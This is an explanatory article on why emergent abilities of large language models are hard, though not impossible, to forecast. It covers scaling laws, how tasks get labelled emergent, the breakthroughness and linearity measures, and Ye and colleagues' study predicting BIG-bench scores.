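# Why emergent abilities of language models are harder to predict than other abilities, yet not wholly unpredictable

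## What an emergent ability is, and how a forecast of one is scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, tend to improve as developers make them bigger and train them on more text. Much of this improvement is gradual, but on some tests, small models of several sizes do no better than guessing, and then a larger model of similar design does well. Researchers call an ability that appears this way emergent, and since 2022 they have disagreed about how predictable these abilities are.

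### Why loss falls smoothly and task scores need not

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, at each point in a text. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 2.30 if it was one tenth. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical weights that determine its output, to make the penalty slightly smaller, and repeats this over billions of tokens. This phase is called pretraining, and the average penalty on text is the pretraining loss, so a lower loss means better predictions.

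Scale means the size of a training run. People measure it by the number of parameters, the amount of training text, or compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOPs). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs (6 × 175 billion × 300 billion).

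Kaplan and colleagues trained models of very different sizes and found that loss fell along a power law. For a model with $N$ parameters and plenty of data,

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where $N_c$ is a constant that comes from fitting the curve. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, whatever size one starts from. The fall is steady and also slow: to halve the loss by adding parameters alone, one would need about nine thousand times as many. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the form that is now most common, which has separate terms for parameters and for the number of training tokens $D$:

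$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the part of the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and the other constants again come from fitting.

These formulas summarize experiments, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats them as local models that may have different slopes in different regimes. They also depend on careful tuning. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 combinations of training settings (such as the learning rate) at each model size, they could see no law in their small models, but with 256 combinations they got an accurate one. So the smooth trend has been shown only for well-tuned runs within the tested range.

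A downstream task is a test of one particular ability, such as adding three-digit numbers, and its score can behave quite differently from the loss. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) explain in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that this can happen because any one task is a tiny fraction of everything the model predicts. If addition problems supply one token in every 100,000, and the loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 0.5 between one model and the next, that improvement lowers the average loss by 0.000045, too little to notice on a graph. They compare this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than a given day. In their main example, GPT-3 added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time in every version below 6 billion parameters, 8% of the time at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

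The smooth total loss may even be made up entirely of abrupt improvements. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes an argument for this from Michaud and others. Suppose a model has to learn many separate skills, and the weight of each skill in the loss follows a power law, with a few that matter a great deal and a long tail that hardly matter. Then the loss follows a power law too. The model can learn a skill all at once and the total loss still looks smooth, because there are many skills and most of them reduce it only slightly.

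Irregular task curves aren't rare. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and judged that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. Some of the other 28 had sudden breakthroughs, while others were noisy, had no trend, or got worse as loss fell. The proportion depends on the study's setup. One question-answering test had an irregular curve there but a clean one in another group's experiments. Still, the results show that a smooth loss curve doesn't guarantee smooth scores.

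### Wei and colleagues' definition

An ability is usually called emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models" and extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. This definition comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). On a scaling curve, a plot of score against scale, scores stay near chance until scale passes some threshold, then climb to well above chance.

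The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that academic papers use this definition more than any other. The media often use the term for anything a model learns from next-token prediction without being explicitly trained for it, while Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell would reserve it for cases where researchers can find a new and simpler mechanism inside the model. Wei and colleagues' definition is the relevant one for forecasts of test scores, because those forecasts don't depend on what happens inside the model.

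Wei and colleagues join the two parts with a "thus", implying that extrapolation fails because small models lack the ability. That is true only of extrapolation in a narrow sense. An ability may be absent from every small model in one company's series when the size at which it tends to appear is already known from another company's models. A forecaster who knows that size can expect the jump without relying on the small models' flat scores. Extrapolation can also fail when the small models do have the ability, if the score rises with size and later falls.

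A flat region can mislead experts. Word in Context tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one worked example in the prompt, even the largest versions of GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained with around 5 × 10²³ FLOPs, did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause and suggested building a different kind of model. But more scale was enough. Google's PaLM, which has the same general architecture as GPT-3, later scored above chance with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ training FLOPs.

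The threshold for an ability can also differ between models. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 began to improve at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, while LaMDA, a Google model, did so only at about 10²³. Wei and colleagues add that better training data may make an ability emerge at a smaller scale.

The second part of the definition makes predictability harder to study. If "emergent" means, in part, that extrapolation failed, then "emergent abilities are hard to predict" is partly true by definition, and no experiment could overturn it. But the definition covers only one method, extending the curve of scores, and one kind of evidence, the scores of smaller models. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) likewise attributes the difficulty to smaller models' performance, which looks the same across scales. If four small models each score 25% on a four-choice test, their scores don't show whether the next model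 will score 25% or 60%.

The size of the errors for a given predictor with given evidence remains an empirical question. There is also evidence besides the scores. When Wei and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answers for six emergent tasks, it was already improving among small models whose scores were close to chance. This was a sign of progress while the scores were still flat, but it did not let them work out the scale at which the scores would rise.

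Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, used results from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by researchers. They trained ordinary machine-learning predictors on various language models' scores, then had the predictors estimate scores held back from training. Emergent tasks were only slightly harder to predict than the rest. Some forecasts of emergent tasks were accurate, for example when the training data included a related emergent task. The significance of this finding depends on what the predictors had to predict and what data they were trained on.

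### Three questions under one word

"Predictable" can mean that a model's score on a task can be forecast. Ye and colleagues study predictability in this sense. Their predictors take a model family, a number of parameters, a task and the number of worked examples in the prompt, and return a score between 0 and 1.

A developer planning the next model may care more about the scale at which an ability will appear. Score forecasts for every size would include this information, since the ability appears at the size where the predicted score first rises above chance. But forecasts that are accurate on average can still miss that point. If only the largest of ten models scores above chance, someone who forecasts chance for all ten is right about nine of them but fails to predict that the ability will appear. A forecaster who predicts the right scale may still not know how high the score will go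 beyond it.

A forecast can also be about when an ability will appear within a single training run. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) define the point of emergence as the earliest training step at which the model's most likely next token is the correct answer. They looked for it in Pythia, a family of open models with snapshots saved throughout training. At each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, they had ten runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine random choices such as the initial weights. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, the ability emerged at different steps for different seeds and earlier on average in larger models, though in some of the smaller models it never emerged.

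Forecasts of this last sort can do well under favourable conditions. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small models on an artificial language, varying only the random seed, and tracked an internal pattern that forms before a model can copy repeated sequences. The order in which the runs formed the pattern almost exactly matched the order in which they gained the ability (a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is perfect). The pattern gave a median of 975 steps' notice, about 15% of training. A threshold on the training loss predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice, when the ability was already emerging. The study is a single-author preprint about two-layer models and an ability whose precursor researchers already knew. Howe also treats forecasting across model sizes as a separate problem, so this result is not evidence that anyone can predict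 what a larger model will do.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

Ye and colleagues use "interpolation" to mean predicting the score for a new combination of model, task and settings when each part has appeared in the records at least once. For example, if the records contain the largest PaLM model's scores on a task with one and with three worked examples in the prompt, predicting its score with two is interpolation. This is fairly easy even if the task is emergent, because any jump that PaLM made is already in the records.

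Extrapolation here means predicting the performance of a model larger than any used to fit the prediction. For an emergent ability, the forecaster then has results only from models below the threshold, where performance is flat. A curve fitted to those results won't predict what happens above the threshold, however well it fits. Ye and colleagues work mainly with interpolation and list this among their limitations; when they did try to predict larger models, the task remained difficult. Their finding is therefore mostly about filling gaps in a table of results, and shouldn't be read as a claim about models that nobody has trained yet.

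### Two measures of error

Suppose there are $n$ scores to predict. Write $y_i$ for each actual score, $\hat{y}_i$ for the forecast of it, and $\bar{y}$ for the average of the actual scores. The root mean square error is

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}$$

and the coefficient of determination is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\bar{y} - y_i)^2}$$

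RMSE is a typical size of error, in the same units as the scores, with large errors weighted more heavily. R² compares the forecaster with someone who knows only the average and guesses it every time. It is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than the average, and it goes below 0 when they are worse. Here is an invented emergent task with four models:

| Parameters | Actual score | Forecast | Error | Squared error |
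|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 6 billion | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 13 billion | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| 175 billion | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.0400 |

The squared errors add up to 0.055. Dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives an RMSE of about 0.12. The average actual score is 0.225, and the squared distances of the four scores from it add up to 0.4475, so R² is 1 − 0.055/0.4475, or about 0.88. A forecaster who extends the flat region and predicts 0 for every model gets an RMSE of 0.40 and an R² of −0.45. The negative R² means this forecast is worse than guessing the average score for every model, and nearly all of its error comes from the largest model.

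The two measures can disagree badly. Suppose the four models score 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20 on a different task, and the forecaster makes the same four errors as in the table. RMSE is still 0.12, but R² drops to −10 because the scores hardly differ from one another, which shrinks the denominator to 0.005. Ye and colleagues warn that RMSE can be low merely because a task's scores barely change, and that R² has a different denominator for every group of tasks. If scores on emergent tasks are more spread out than scores on the others, a predictor can make larger errors on the emergent tasks and still get the same R².

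## Sorting tasks into emergent and non-emergent

Researchers must decide which tasks are emergent before they can compare prediction errors on those tasks with errors on the rest. Ye and colleagues took their labels from Wei and colleagues, who had sorted all of BIG-bench's tasks by looking at their scaling curves. BIG-bench's developers had a formula for a similar purpose, and in 2025 Lourie, Hu and Cho sorted another collection of tasks into six kinds. A task's label depends partly on the sorting method and partly on which models the researchers tested and how they posed the questions.

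### Sorting by eye

Wei and colleagues used results from three model families. Their paper lists eight versions of GPT-3 (125 million to 175 billion parameters), thirteen of LaMDA (2.1 million to 137 billion) and three of PaLM (8, 62 and 540 billion). They applied their own definition of emergence and set no numerical cutoff for "near random", because any cutoff would also be subjective. Two of them went through the tasks together and agreed with confidence on every task they labelled emergent. Nobody knows how often two people working separately would have disagreed.

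Their appendix names the tasks in each group, and counting them gives these totals:

| Label | Tasks | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothly increasing | 58 | Scores rise predictably with scale | Date understanding |
| Emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | Near chance, then well above it, within one of these families | Word unscrambling |
| Emergent with PaLM | 42 | Near chance for GPT-3 and LaMDA, well above it for a PaLM model | English proverbs |
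| Flat | 45 | No model beats chance | Sudoku |
| Other | 40 | None of the above | Spelling bee |

That makes 67 emergent tasks out of 210 (32%) and 58 smooth ones (28%). Of the 40 tasks in the last row, models beat chance on 27, but their scores had no relation to scale. Scores got worse with scale on 5, while 3 had too few examples to judge and 3 had incomplete results. One of the remaining two was "arithmetic", which emerged at 1 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues noted that it fitted none of their groups, so it is missing from both of their lists of emergent tasks even though they described it as emergent.

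If the other 143 tasks count as "non-emergent", that group includes smooth, flat and erratic curves, and more than half of them aren't smooth. The flat tasks cause particular trouble when comparing prediction errors, because a predictor can get a small error on them by always forecasting chance-level performance.

A task's subject is a poor predictor of its label. BIG-bench's contributors tagged their tasks with keywords, and Wei and colleagues found that the five keywords with the highest share of emergent tasks were analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Arithmetic and mathematics ranked relatively low, which surprised the researchers because some of the first known examples of emergence were arithmetic. Even closely related tasks got different labels. "Simple arithmetic" is smooth, "modified arithmetic" is emergent and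 "multistep arithmetic" is flat. The clearest pattern was that 8 of the 13 visual reasoning tasks were flat, with no model beating chance, as one would expect of models built for text.

### Linearity and breakthroughness

BIG-bench's developers, Srivastava and colleagues, described each curve with two numbers. Linearity measures how reliably performance improves with scale, and breakthroughness measures how far a model learns the task only beyond a critical scale. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, reprint the formulas. Let $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ be the scores of a family's models, from the smallest model to the largest. Both measures start from the overall improvement,

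$$I = \operatorname{sign}\left(\arg\max_i y_i - \arg\min_i y_i\right)\left(\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i\right)$$

This is the gap between the best and worst scores, with a minus sign if the best score came from a smaller model than the worst one did. To get the two measures, one divides $I$ by a typical step between neighbouring models:

$$\text{linearity} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}_i\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}} \qquad \text{breakthroughness} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}$$

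The only difference is that linearity uses the mean of the squared steps and breakthroughness uses their median. One very large step raises the mean a great deal and barely affects the median. Here are both measures for two invented families of six models, one that improves steadily and one that jumps:

| | Steady | Jumping |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.50, 0.51 |
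| Steps | 0.1 five times | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.47, 0.01 |
| Overall improvement | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Root mean square step | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Root median square step | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Linearity | 5 | 2.4 |
| Breakthroughness | 5 | 51 |

The two families improve by almost the same amount overall, but breakthroughness is ten times as high for the one that jumps. Linearity is lower for that family, and its range is much narrower. Its maximum is the number of steps, which is 5 here, and it reaches that value only if all the steps are equal. For scores that never fall, its minimum is the square root of the number of steps, about 2.24, which occurs when all the improvement comes in a single step.

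Breakthroughness has no maximum, and this makes it sensitive to small fluctuations in the flat region. With the scores 0, 0.02, 0, 0.02, 0.50 and 0.52, the jump is practically the same as before and linearity is still 2.4, but breakthroughness drops from 51 to 26 because the typical small step is now 0.02. If the small models all scored exactly 0, the median step could be 0 and the formula would have no finite value. A high number can therefore come from a large jump or just from a very steady flat region.

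The formulas also use only the order of the models by size, not how far apart the sizes are. This matters for a family like GPT-3, in which each version up to 13 billion parameters is 1.7 to 2.8 times as large as the one before, but the next is 13 times as large. Suppose a score rose by exactly 5 points with every doubling of parameters. With eight models, each larger than the last by the same factor, linearity and breakthroughness would both be 7. With GPT-3's actual sizes, linearity is 5.9 and breakthroughness is 9.3, because the wide gap at the top makes a steady trend look a little like a breakthrough.

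For these reasons, it makes sense to use the formula to find candidate emergent tasks. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used breakthroughness this way in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, calling it the "emergence score". They wrote that a high score only suggests emergence, and they checked their results against Wei and colleagues' hand labels.

The two methods do agree on some well-known cases. Modified arithmetic has high breakthroughness and is labeled emergent, while a question-answering task called qa_wikidata and a grammar task called linguistic_mappings have high linearity and are labeled smooth. Ye and colleagues' predictor did very well on all three tasks, including modified arithmetic.

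Some evidence also suggests that the distinction doesn't depend on measuring scale by model size. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) selected 12 BIG-bench tasks with a linear pattern and 6 with a breakthrough pattern, then plotted accuracy against perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. Accuracy on the breakthrough tasks climbed steeply once perplexity fell below 8, a loss of about 2.08, while accuracy on the linear tasks rose gradually. At the same point, the 30-billion and 175-billion-parameter models began to separate right answers from wrong ones more sharply on the breakthrough tasks. Since the researchers chose these 18 tasks as examples of the two patterns, the result is only weak evidence of how easily the rest of BIG-bench would divide.

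### Six kinds of curve

A sorting with only two groups hides most of the ways in which a curve can be irregular. For their 46 tasks, which came from a study by Gadre and others and included some from BIG-bench, Lourie, Hu and Cho plotted accuracy against pretraining loss instead of model size. They called a task predictable if the points fell close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as taking its exponential. A straight line is easy to extend to larger models. The other five labels describe ways of failing this test:

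- Inverse: accuracy falls as the loss improves.
- Nonmonotonic: accuracy changes direction along the way.
- Noisy: the improvement is too scattered for a close fit.
- Trendless: accuracy has no clear relation to the loss.
- Breakthrough: an S-shaped curve fits better than a straight line.

An S-shaped curve can fit the complete results very well, but while every model tested is still in the flat part before the rise, many different S-curves fit equally well.

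Only 39% of the tasks were predictable, but the other 61% are not all emergent. Breakthroughs are just one of the five irregular kinds, and the text of the paper gives no separate total for them. A task can therefore be difficult to extrapolate without being emergent. Wei and colleagues' tally supports this, with 28% of tasks improving smoothly, although a good part of the rest are tasks that no model could yet do.

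If many non-emergent tasks are noisy or change direction, a small gap in predictability between them and emergent tasks may mean either that emergent tasks are fairly predictable or that both groups are fairly unpredictable.

### What can change a label

Lourie, Hu and Cho also tested whether a task keeps its label in a different experiment. Ten of the 46 tasks also appear in a study by Magnusson and others, who trained models on some of the same text. Lourie, Hu and Cho took 200 model snapshots from that study, covering five model sizes from 20 million to 1 billion parameters, five training corpora and eight points in training. They measured the loss of the models from both studies on the same text, a web collection called C4, so that the curves shared a horizontal axis.

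They highlight three tasks whose curves differed between Gadre's experiments and Magnusson's. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, was nonmonotonic in Gadre's experiments but followed a clean trend in Magnusson's. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no clear trend in Magnusson's results, but only because the models' losses covered too narrow a range. Gadre's models covered a wider range, so the trend was easier to see. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, accuracy improved in both studies, but the curves differed greatly in shape and noise.

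The two studies differed in several ways at once, so comparing them can't isolate a cause. They used different model architectures, prompts and numbers of worked examples, and Gadre's version of CommonsenseQA had fewer answer choices, which raises the score expected from guessing. Some questions were multiple-choice in one study and fill-in-the-blank in the other. One evaluation kit had wrong answers in its key for SIQA, a test of social reasoning, and Lourie, Hu and Cho left that test out of their analysis. Some combination of these seemingly minor differences changed whether performance on CommonsenseQA appeared predictable.

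When models seem to improve also depends on the text used to measure their loss. On a conversational question-answering test, models trained on the RedPajama corpus seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the order reversed, even though the models and their answers were the same.

When few model sizes are tested, a gradual rise can look like a jump. Wei and colleagues list four versions of Gopher, a DeepMind model family from 2021, and the two largest have 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the smaller versions scored no better than chance and the largest scored more than 20 points above it. The ability may have appeared abruptly between the two largest sizes, but a steady rise of 4 points per doubling would have produced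 the same 21-point difference over the 5.3 doublings between them. Schaeffer and colleagues name too few large models as one of three possible causes of apparent emergence. Whether TruthfulQA is classed as emergent also depends on which models are tested. Wei and colleagues present it as emergent on the basis of Gopher, but their BIG-bench annotation lists it among the tasks where scores are above chance and unrelated to scale.

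Another cause Schaeffer and colleagues give is a test with too few questions. One of the emergent tasks in the BIG-bench annotation, logical arguments, has only 32. If such a test offers four choices per question, a model that guesses will score above 40% about 4% of the time, so someone who inspects a couple of hundred tasks will probably see a few such lucky scores. Small tests can also hide real progress. A model that can solve 1% of problems will score 0 on a 32-question test nearly three times out of four.

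Some prompts can help large models but not small ones. Chain-of-thought prompting, which encourages a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems only when LaMDA reached 68 billion parameters. A large model's score therefore depends on which prompt the tester used. On Word in Context, giving GPT-3 several worked examples instead of one raised its accuracy slightly above chance, to about 55% on the development questions, but the gain didn't hold up on the official test, and Wei and colleagues didn't think it was a result of scale. Answer formats have a similar effect, since a model may be able to answer a question correctly before it can reliably do so in multiple-choice form. The scoring rule matters too. Over 92% of the hand-labelled emergent abilities come from tests scored by multiple choice or exact match.

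A task can be labelled emergent only after performance on it has jumped. Wei and colleagues described their tasks as emergent or not "thus far", and the PaLM group shows why. Without PaLM's results, those 42 tasks would have been labelled flat, along with the 45 that still are. A forecaster who had only the GPT-3 and LaMDA results would have seen 87 tasks at chance level. Nearly half of them were about to rise with the next model family, but the labels would not have helped the forecaster tell which.

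Scale was not the only reason those tasks moved. On 14 of the 42, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM showed the ability while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models didn't, although it was smaller and trained with less compute (2.9 × 10²³ FLOPs, against 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 5.5 × 10²³ for LaMDA). If Google had stopped at 62 billion parameters, Wei and colleagues could still have labeled these 14 tasks emergent, but the explanation would have to be something other than size, such as the training data or the architecture.

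Whether a task is labelled emergent may depend on the random seed, even when the data, architecture and settings are the same. Zhao and colleagues trained small models on a counting task with many random seeds and calculated linearity and breakthroughness for each seed's scaling curve. Performance climbed steadily for some seeds and broke through suddenly for others. Most studies of large models have only one training run per size, so we can't tell from them whether a second run would have led to the same label.

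### Replies to the 39% figure

Several later papers are more optimistic about forecasting task scores. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) argues that one can predict accuracy directly from the training budget, without first predicting the loss, mainly on the condition that the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. The paper reports that a formula with two constants described accuracy well in experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. It still warns that some metrics are likely to produce thresholds or reversals, and tries to flag them.

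These results needn't contradict the 39% figure. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites both and notes that accuracy often follows simple power laws in controlled conditions. It also cites studies in which models with similar training compute differ greatly after post-training, which is further training to make a model follow instructions or reason better. A company that scales up one training recipe and tests every model the same way is therefore more likely to get a smooth curve than someone comparing models from many sources. But CommonsenseQA was irregular even in Gadre's controlled experiments.

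*Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, which shares three authors with the 39% paper, uses a small neural network instead of a single formula because task curves have many shapes. The network, NeuNeu, estimates a range for a language model's accuracy at a later point in its training run. Its inputs are the accuracies measured so far, the amounts of compute between measurements, and the probabilities that the language model assigns to 256,000 tokens of text. The researchers trained NeuNeu on 144 publicly available runs of models with between 90 million and 1 billion parameters.

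For the test, NeuNeu received the first 20% of a new training run and forecast the other 80%. Across 66 tasks, its forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points. A logistic curve (a kind of S-curve) fitted separately to each task was off by an average of 3.56 points, even though it was given the true later losses. Most of NeuNeu's advantage came from using the earlier accuracies with a flexible model; the token probabilities contributed only about a tenth of it. NeuNeu also worked on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, on a model that isn't a pure transformer, and on 13 tasks withheld from its training. Its forecast ranges, which were meant to contain 80% of the results, contained 77.6%.

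The 66 tasks seem to be the 57 subjects of MMLU plus nine other tests, since weighting the published errors that way reproduces both overall averages. The evidence is therefore less broad than the number of tasks suggests, but the improvement also holds on the nine other tests alone, where the average error is 1.8 points for NeuNeu and 3.6 for the logistic curves. On CommonsenseQA, which changed its label between experiments, the error falls from 4.7 points to 2.6. BoolQ remains difficult. NeuNeu is off by 5.3 points there, while always guessing the task's average accuracy would be off by 7.0. BoolQ is also the only listed test where another method did slightly better than NeuNeu.

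Irregular curves can therefore contain patterns that a fixed formula misses, which counts against the pessimistic reading of the 39% figure. This is weaker evidence that emergent abilities in larger models can be predicted. NeuNeu predicts a run's later scores from its beginning, so a developer would have to start training the large model before getting a forecast. All the tasks are also classification tests, where a model picks from given answers, and a low average error can hide a jump that NeuNeu failed to predict.

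*Small-Scale Experiments*, by Lourie, Cho and others, also cites the 39% figure and proposes an alternative to forecasting task scores. Researchers often want to know which of two designs is better, and they may not need such forecasts to find out. Mayilvahanan and others had earlier found that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they reach the same pretraining loss, even if they differ in size or architecture. If that is right, the design that reaches each loss with less compute will also reach each ability with less compute, including abilities that nobody predicted.

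The paper applies this to the old question of whether a transformer's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range, should go before or after each block. The researchers trained hundreds of models with 4 million to 134 million parameters. Accuracy on several tests, plotted against loss, followed the same curve for both designs, so the researchers could choose between them by loss. They concluded that normalizing before each block works better, which agrees with current practice.

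The method breaks down if the training data changes, and data is one of the things developers most want to improve. Its predictions of the loss far beyond the tested sizes were also unstable, because small differences between samples of runs led to very different estimates of the loss that no amount of scaling removes. The most important limit is that even if two models with equal loss have equal abilities, no one can predict from this at what loss a new ability will appear. The researchers checked the correspondence on tests such as ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, because they needed tests on which small models already show some progress, which ruled out tasks still in their flat region.

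## Predicting 56,143 BIG-bench results: the study behind the finding

Ye and colleagues used 56,143 records from BIG-bench, each giving one model's score on one task. When they chose the test records at random, the best predictors explained about 95% of the variation in scores. R² was 0.94 on the tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent and 0.95 on the others. The claim that emergent abilities are only slightly harder to predict is based on these two values.

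### The records

The records cover 51 models and 313 subtasks, with 0, 1, 2, 3 or 5 worked examples in the prompt. The subtasks come from 134 of BIG-bench's larger tasks. Three-digit addition, for example, is one subtask of "arithmetic". The study treats each subtask as a separate task. The records include about 70% of the 79,815 possible combinations of model, subtask and number of examples.

| Family | Developer | Released | Training text (tokens) | Parameters |
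|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-G T=0 and BIG-G T=1 | Google | June 2022 | 2.8 trillion | 2 million to 137 billion |
| BIG-G Sparse | Google | June 2022 | 2.8 trillion | 51 million to 46 billion |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 780 billion | 8, 62 and 540 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 300 billion | 125 million to 175 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | November 2021 | 300 billion | 44 million to 280 billion |

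BIG-G T=0 and BIG-G T=1 count as two of the six families, but they have the same sizes, training text and architecture. "T" most likely stands for temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. If so, the two families are the same networks run at two temperatures, and their scores on multiple-choice tests could be almost identical. It would then be easy for a predictor trained on one family's scores to predict the other's.

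Before training anything, the researchers dropped tasks that run as programs and kept those that consist of a fixed list of questions. Of the remaining records, they kept the 93% that used one of three scoring rules: exact match, multiple choice or ROUGE, which measures how much a model's text overlaps with a reference text. They also dropped two model families with only 14 records each, and entries that averaged the scores of several subtasks.

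The study also excluded subtasks with fewer than 100 questions, including at least one emergent task, logical arguments, because their scores are noisy. Even on a 100-question test, a model with a true accuracy of 50% will typically score 5 percentage points above or below that by chance. The best predictors' typical error was also 5 points, so on the shortest tests there may have been little room to improve the predictions.

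Finally, they removed every subtask on which all the models scored zero. If a later model gained one of these abilities, the table would have contained no earlier sign of it, so the filter removes some of the hardest cases to predict. It probably also makes the gap between the two groups look smaller. Most of the removed subtasks would have counted as non-emergent and been easy to predict, so keeping them would have raised that group's R².

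The trees and the neural network receive the exact model and the task's scoring rule, as well as the model family, parameter count, task and number of worked examples. They get three versions of the parameter count, which differ in what they include, and the logarithm of each. Each family, model, task and scoring rule has its own yes-or-no flag, which brings the total to about 380 inputs. The inputs identify each task but don't describe its questions, so a predictor can learn that two tasks are alike only from their scores. The inputs also omit each model's training data and compute, which Ye and colleagues acknowledge a full description of scale would include.

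### Seven predictors

Four of the predictors come from recommender systems, which estimate how a customer would rate a film from the ratings that customers have already given. Here models take the place of customers, and each task with a given number of worked examples takes the place of a film. The simplest predictor adds three constants:

$$\hat{y} = \mu + b_m + b_s$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average score, $b_m$ is how far model $m$ tends to be above or below it, and $b_s$ is the same for task $s$. This formula can't describe an emergent ability. It predicts the same difference between a small model and a large one on every task, whether scores on that task stay flat, rise gradually or jump. A more flexible version adds a product:

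$$\hat{y} = \mu + b_m + b_s + q_s^{\top} p_m$$

Here $p_m$ is a short list of numbers for the model and $q_s$ is a matching list for the task, both learned from the records. Their product lets a model gain more on some tasks than on others. Of the other two recommender methods, one finds the models most similar to the model in question and combines their scores on the task, while the other looks for similar tasks.

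The remaining three predictors learn from the full set of inputs. Two of them, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees, combine many decision trees. Each tree is a chain of questions, such as whether the task is modified arithmetic and then whether the model has more than 50 billion parameters. A tree can represent a jump as easily as a gradual rise. The third predictor is a small multilayer perceptron, an ordinary kind of neural network.

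For the random split, the researchers divided the records into ten parts. They trained on eight, used one to decide when to stop training, and tested on the remaining one, then rotated the parts until every record had been in the test set once.

| Predictor | RMSE | R² | Average correlation within a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and task averages | 0.122 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Averages plus a product | 0.099 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
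| Similar models | 0.071 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Similar tasks | 0.070 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Random forest | 0.055 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.050 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Neural network | 0.050 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

An R² of 0.95 over all the records somewhat overstates how well the predictors forecast the effect of scale. Some tasks are easier than others, and predicting those differences raises R² too. Suppose scores average 0.2 on one task and 0.7 on another, and the models on each task differ from its average by about 0.05. Always guessing the task's average would give an R² of 0.96, even though it ignores how the models differ.

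The last column of the table avoids this problem because it compares predicted and actual scores within each task and then averages over tasks. By this measure, the best predictors are good but clearly imperfect, and the trees do a little better than the neural network, although the two have the same R². Ye and colleagues found that the trees made more very large errors, which RMSE and R² penalize heavily. They recommend the neural network for estimating exact scores and trees for ranking experiments.

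### Emergent tasks and the others

To find out which results were hard to predict, the researchers sorted the neural network's test records into groups and calculated R² for each group. Scores were harder to predict when the prompt contained no worked examples, perhaps because models behave more erratically without them. Scores for the BIG-G families were easier to predict, which the researchers attribute to the families' similar pretraining. They attribute the greater difficulty of predicting Gopher's scores to its small number of records.

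The network's R² was 0.94 on the tasks that Wei and colleagues had labeled emergent by eye and 0.95 on the rest, so it left 6% of the variation unexplained in the first group and 5% in the second. The overall RMSE and R² imply that scores in the whole dataset have a standard deviation of about 0.225. If scores in both groups were that spread out, the typical error would be 0.055 on emergent tasks and 0.050 on the others, a difference of half a percentage point.

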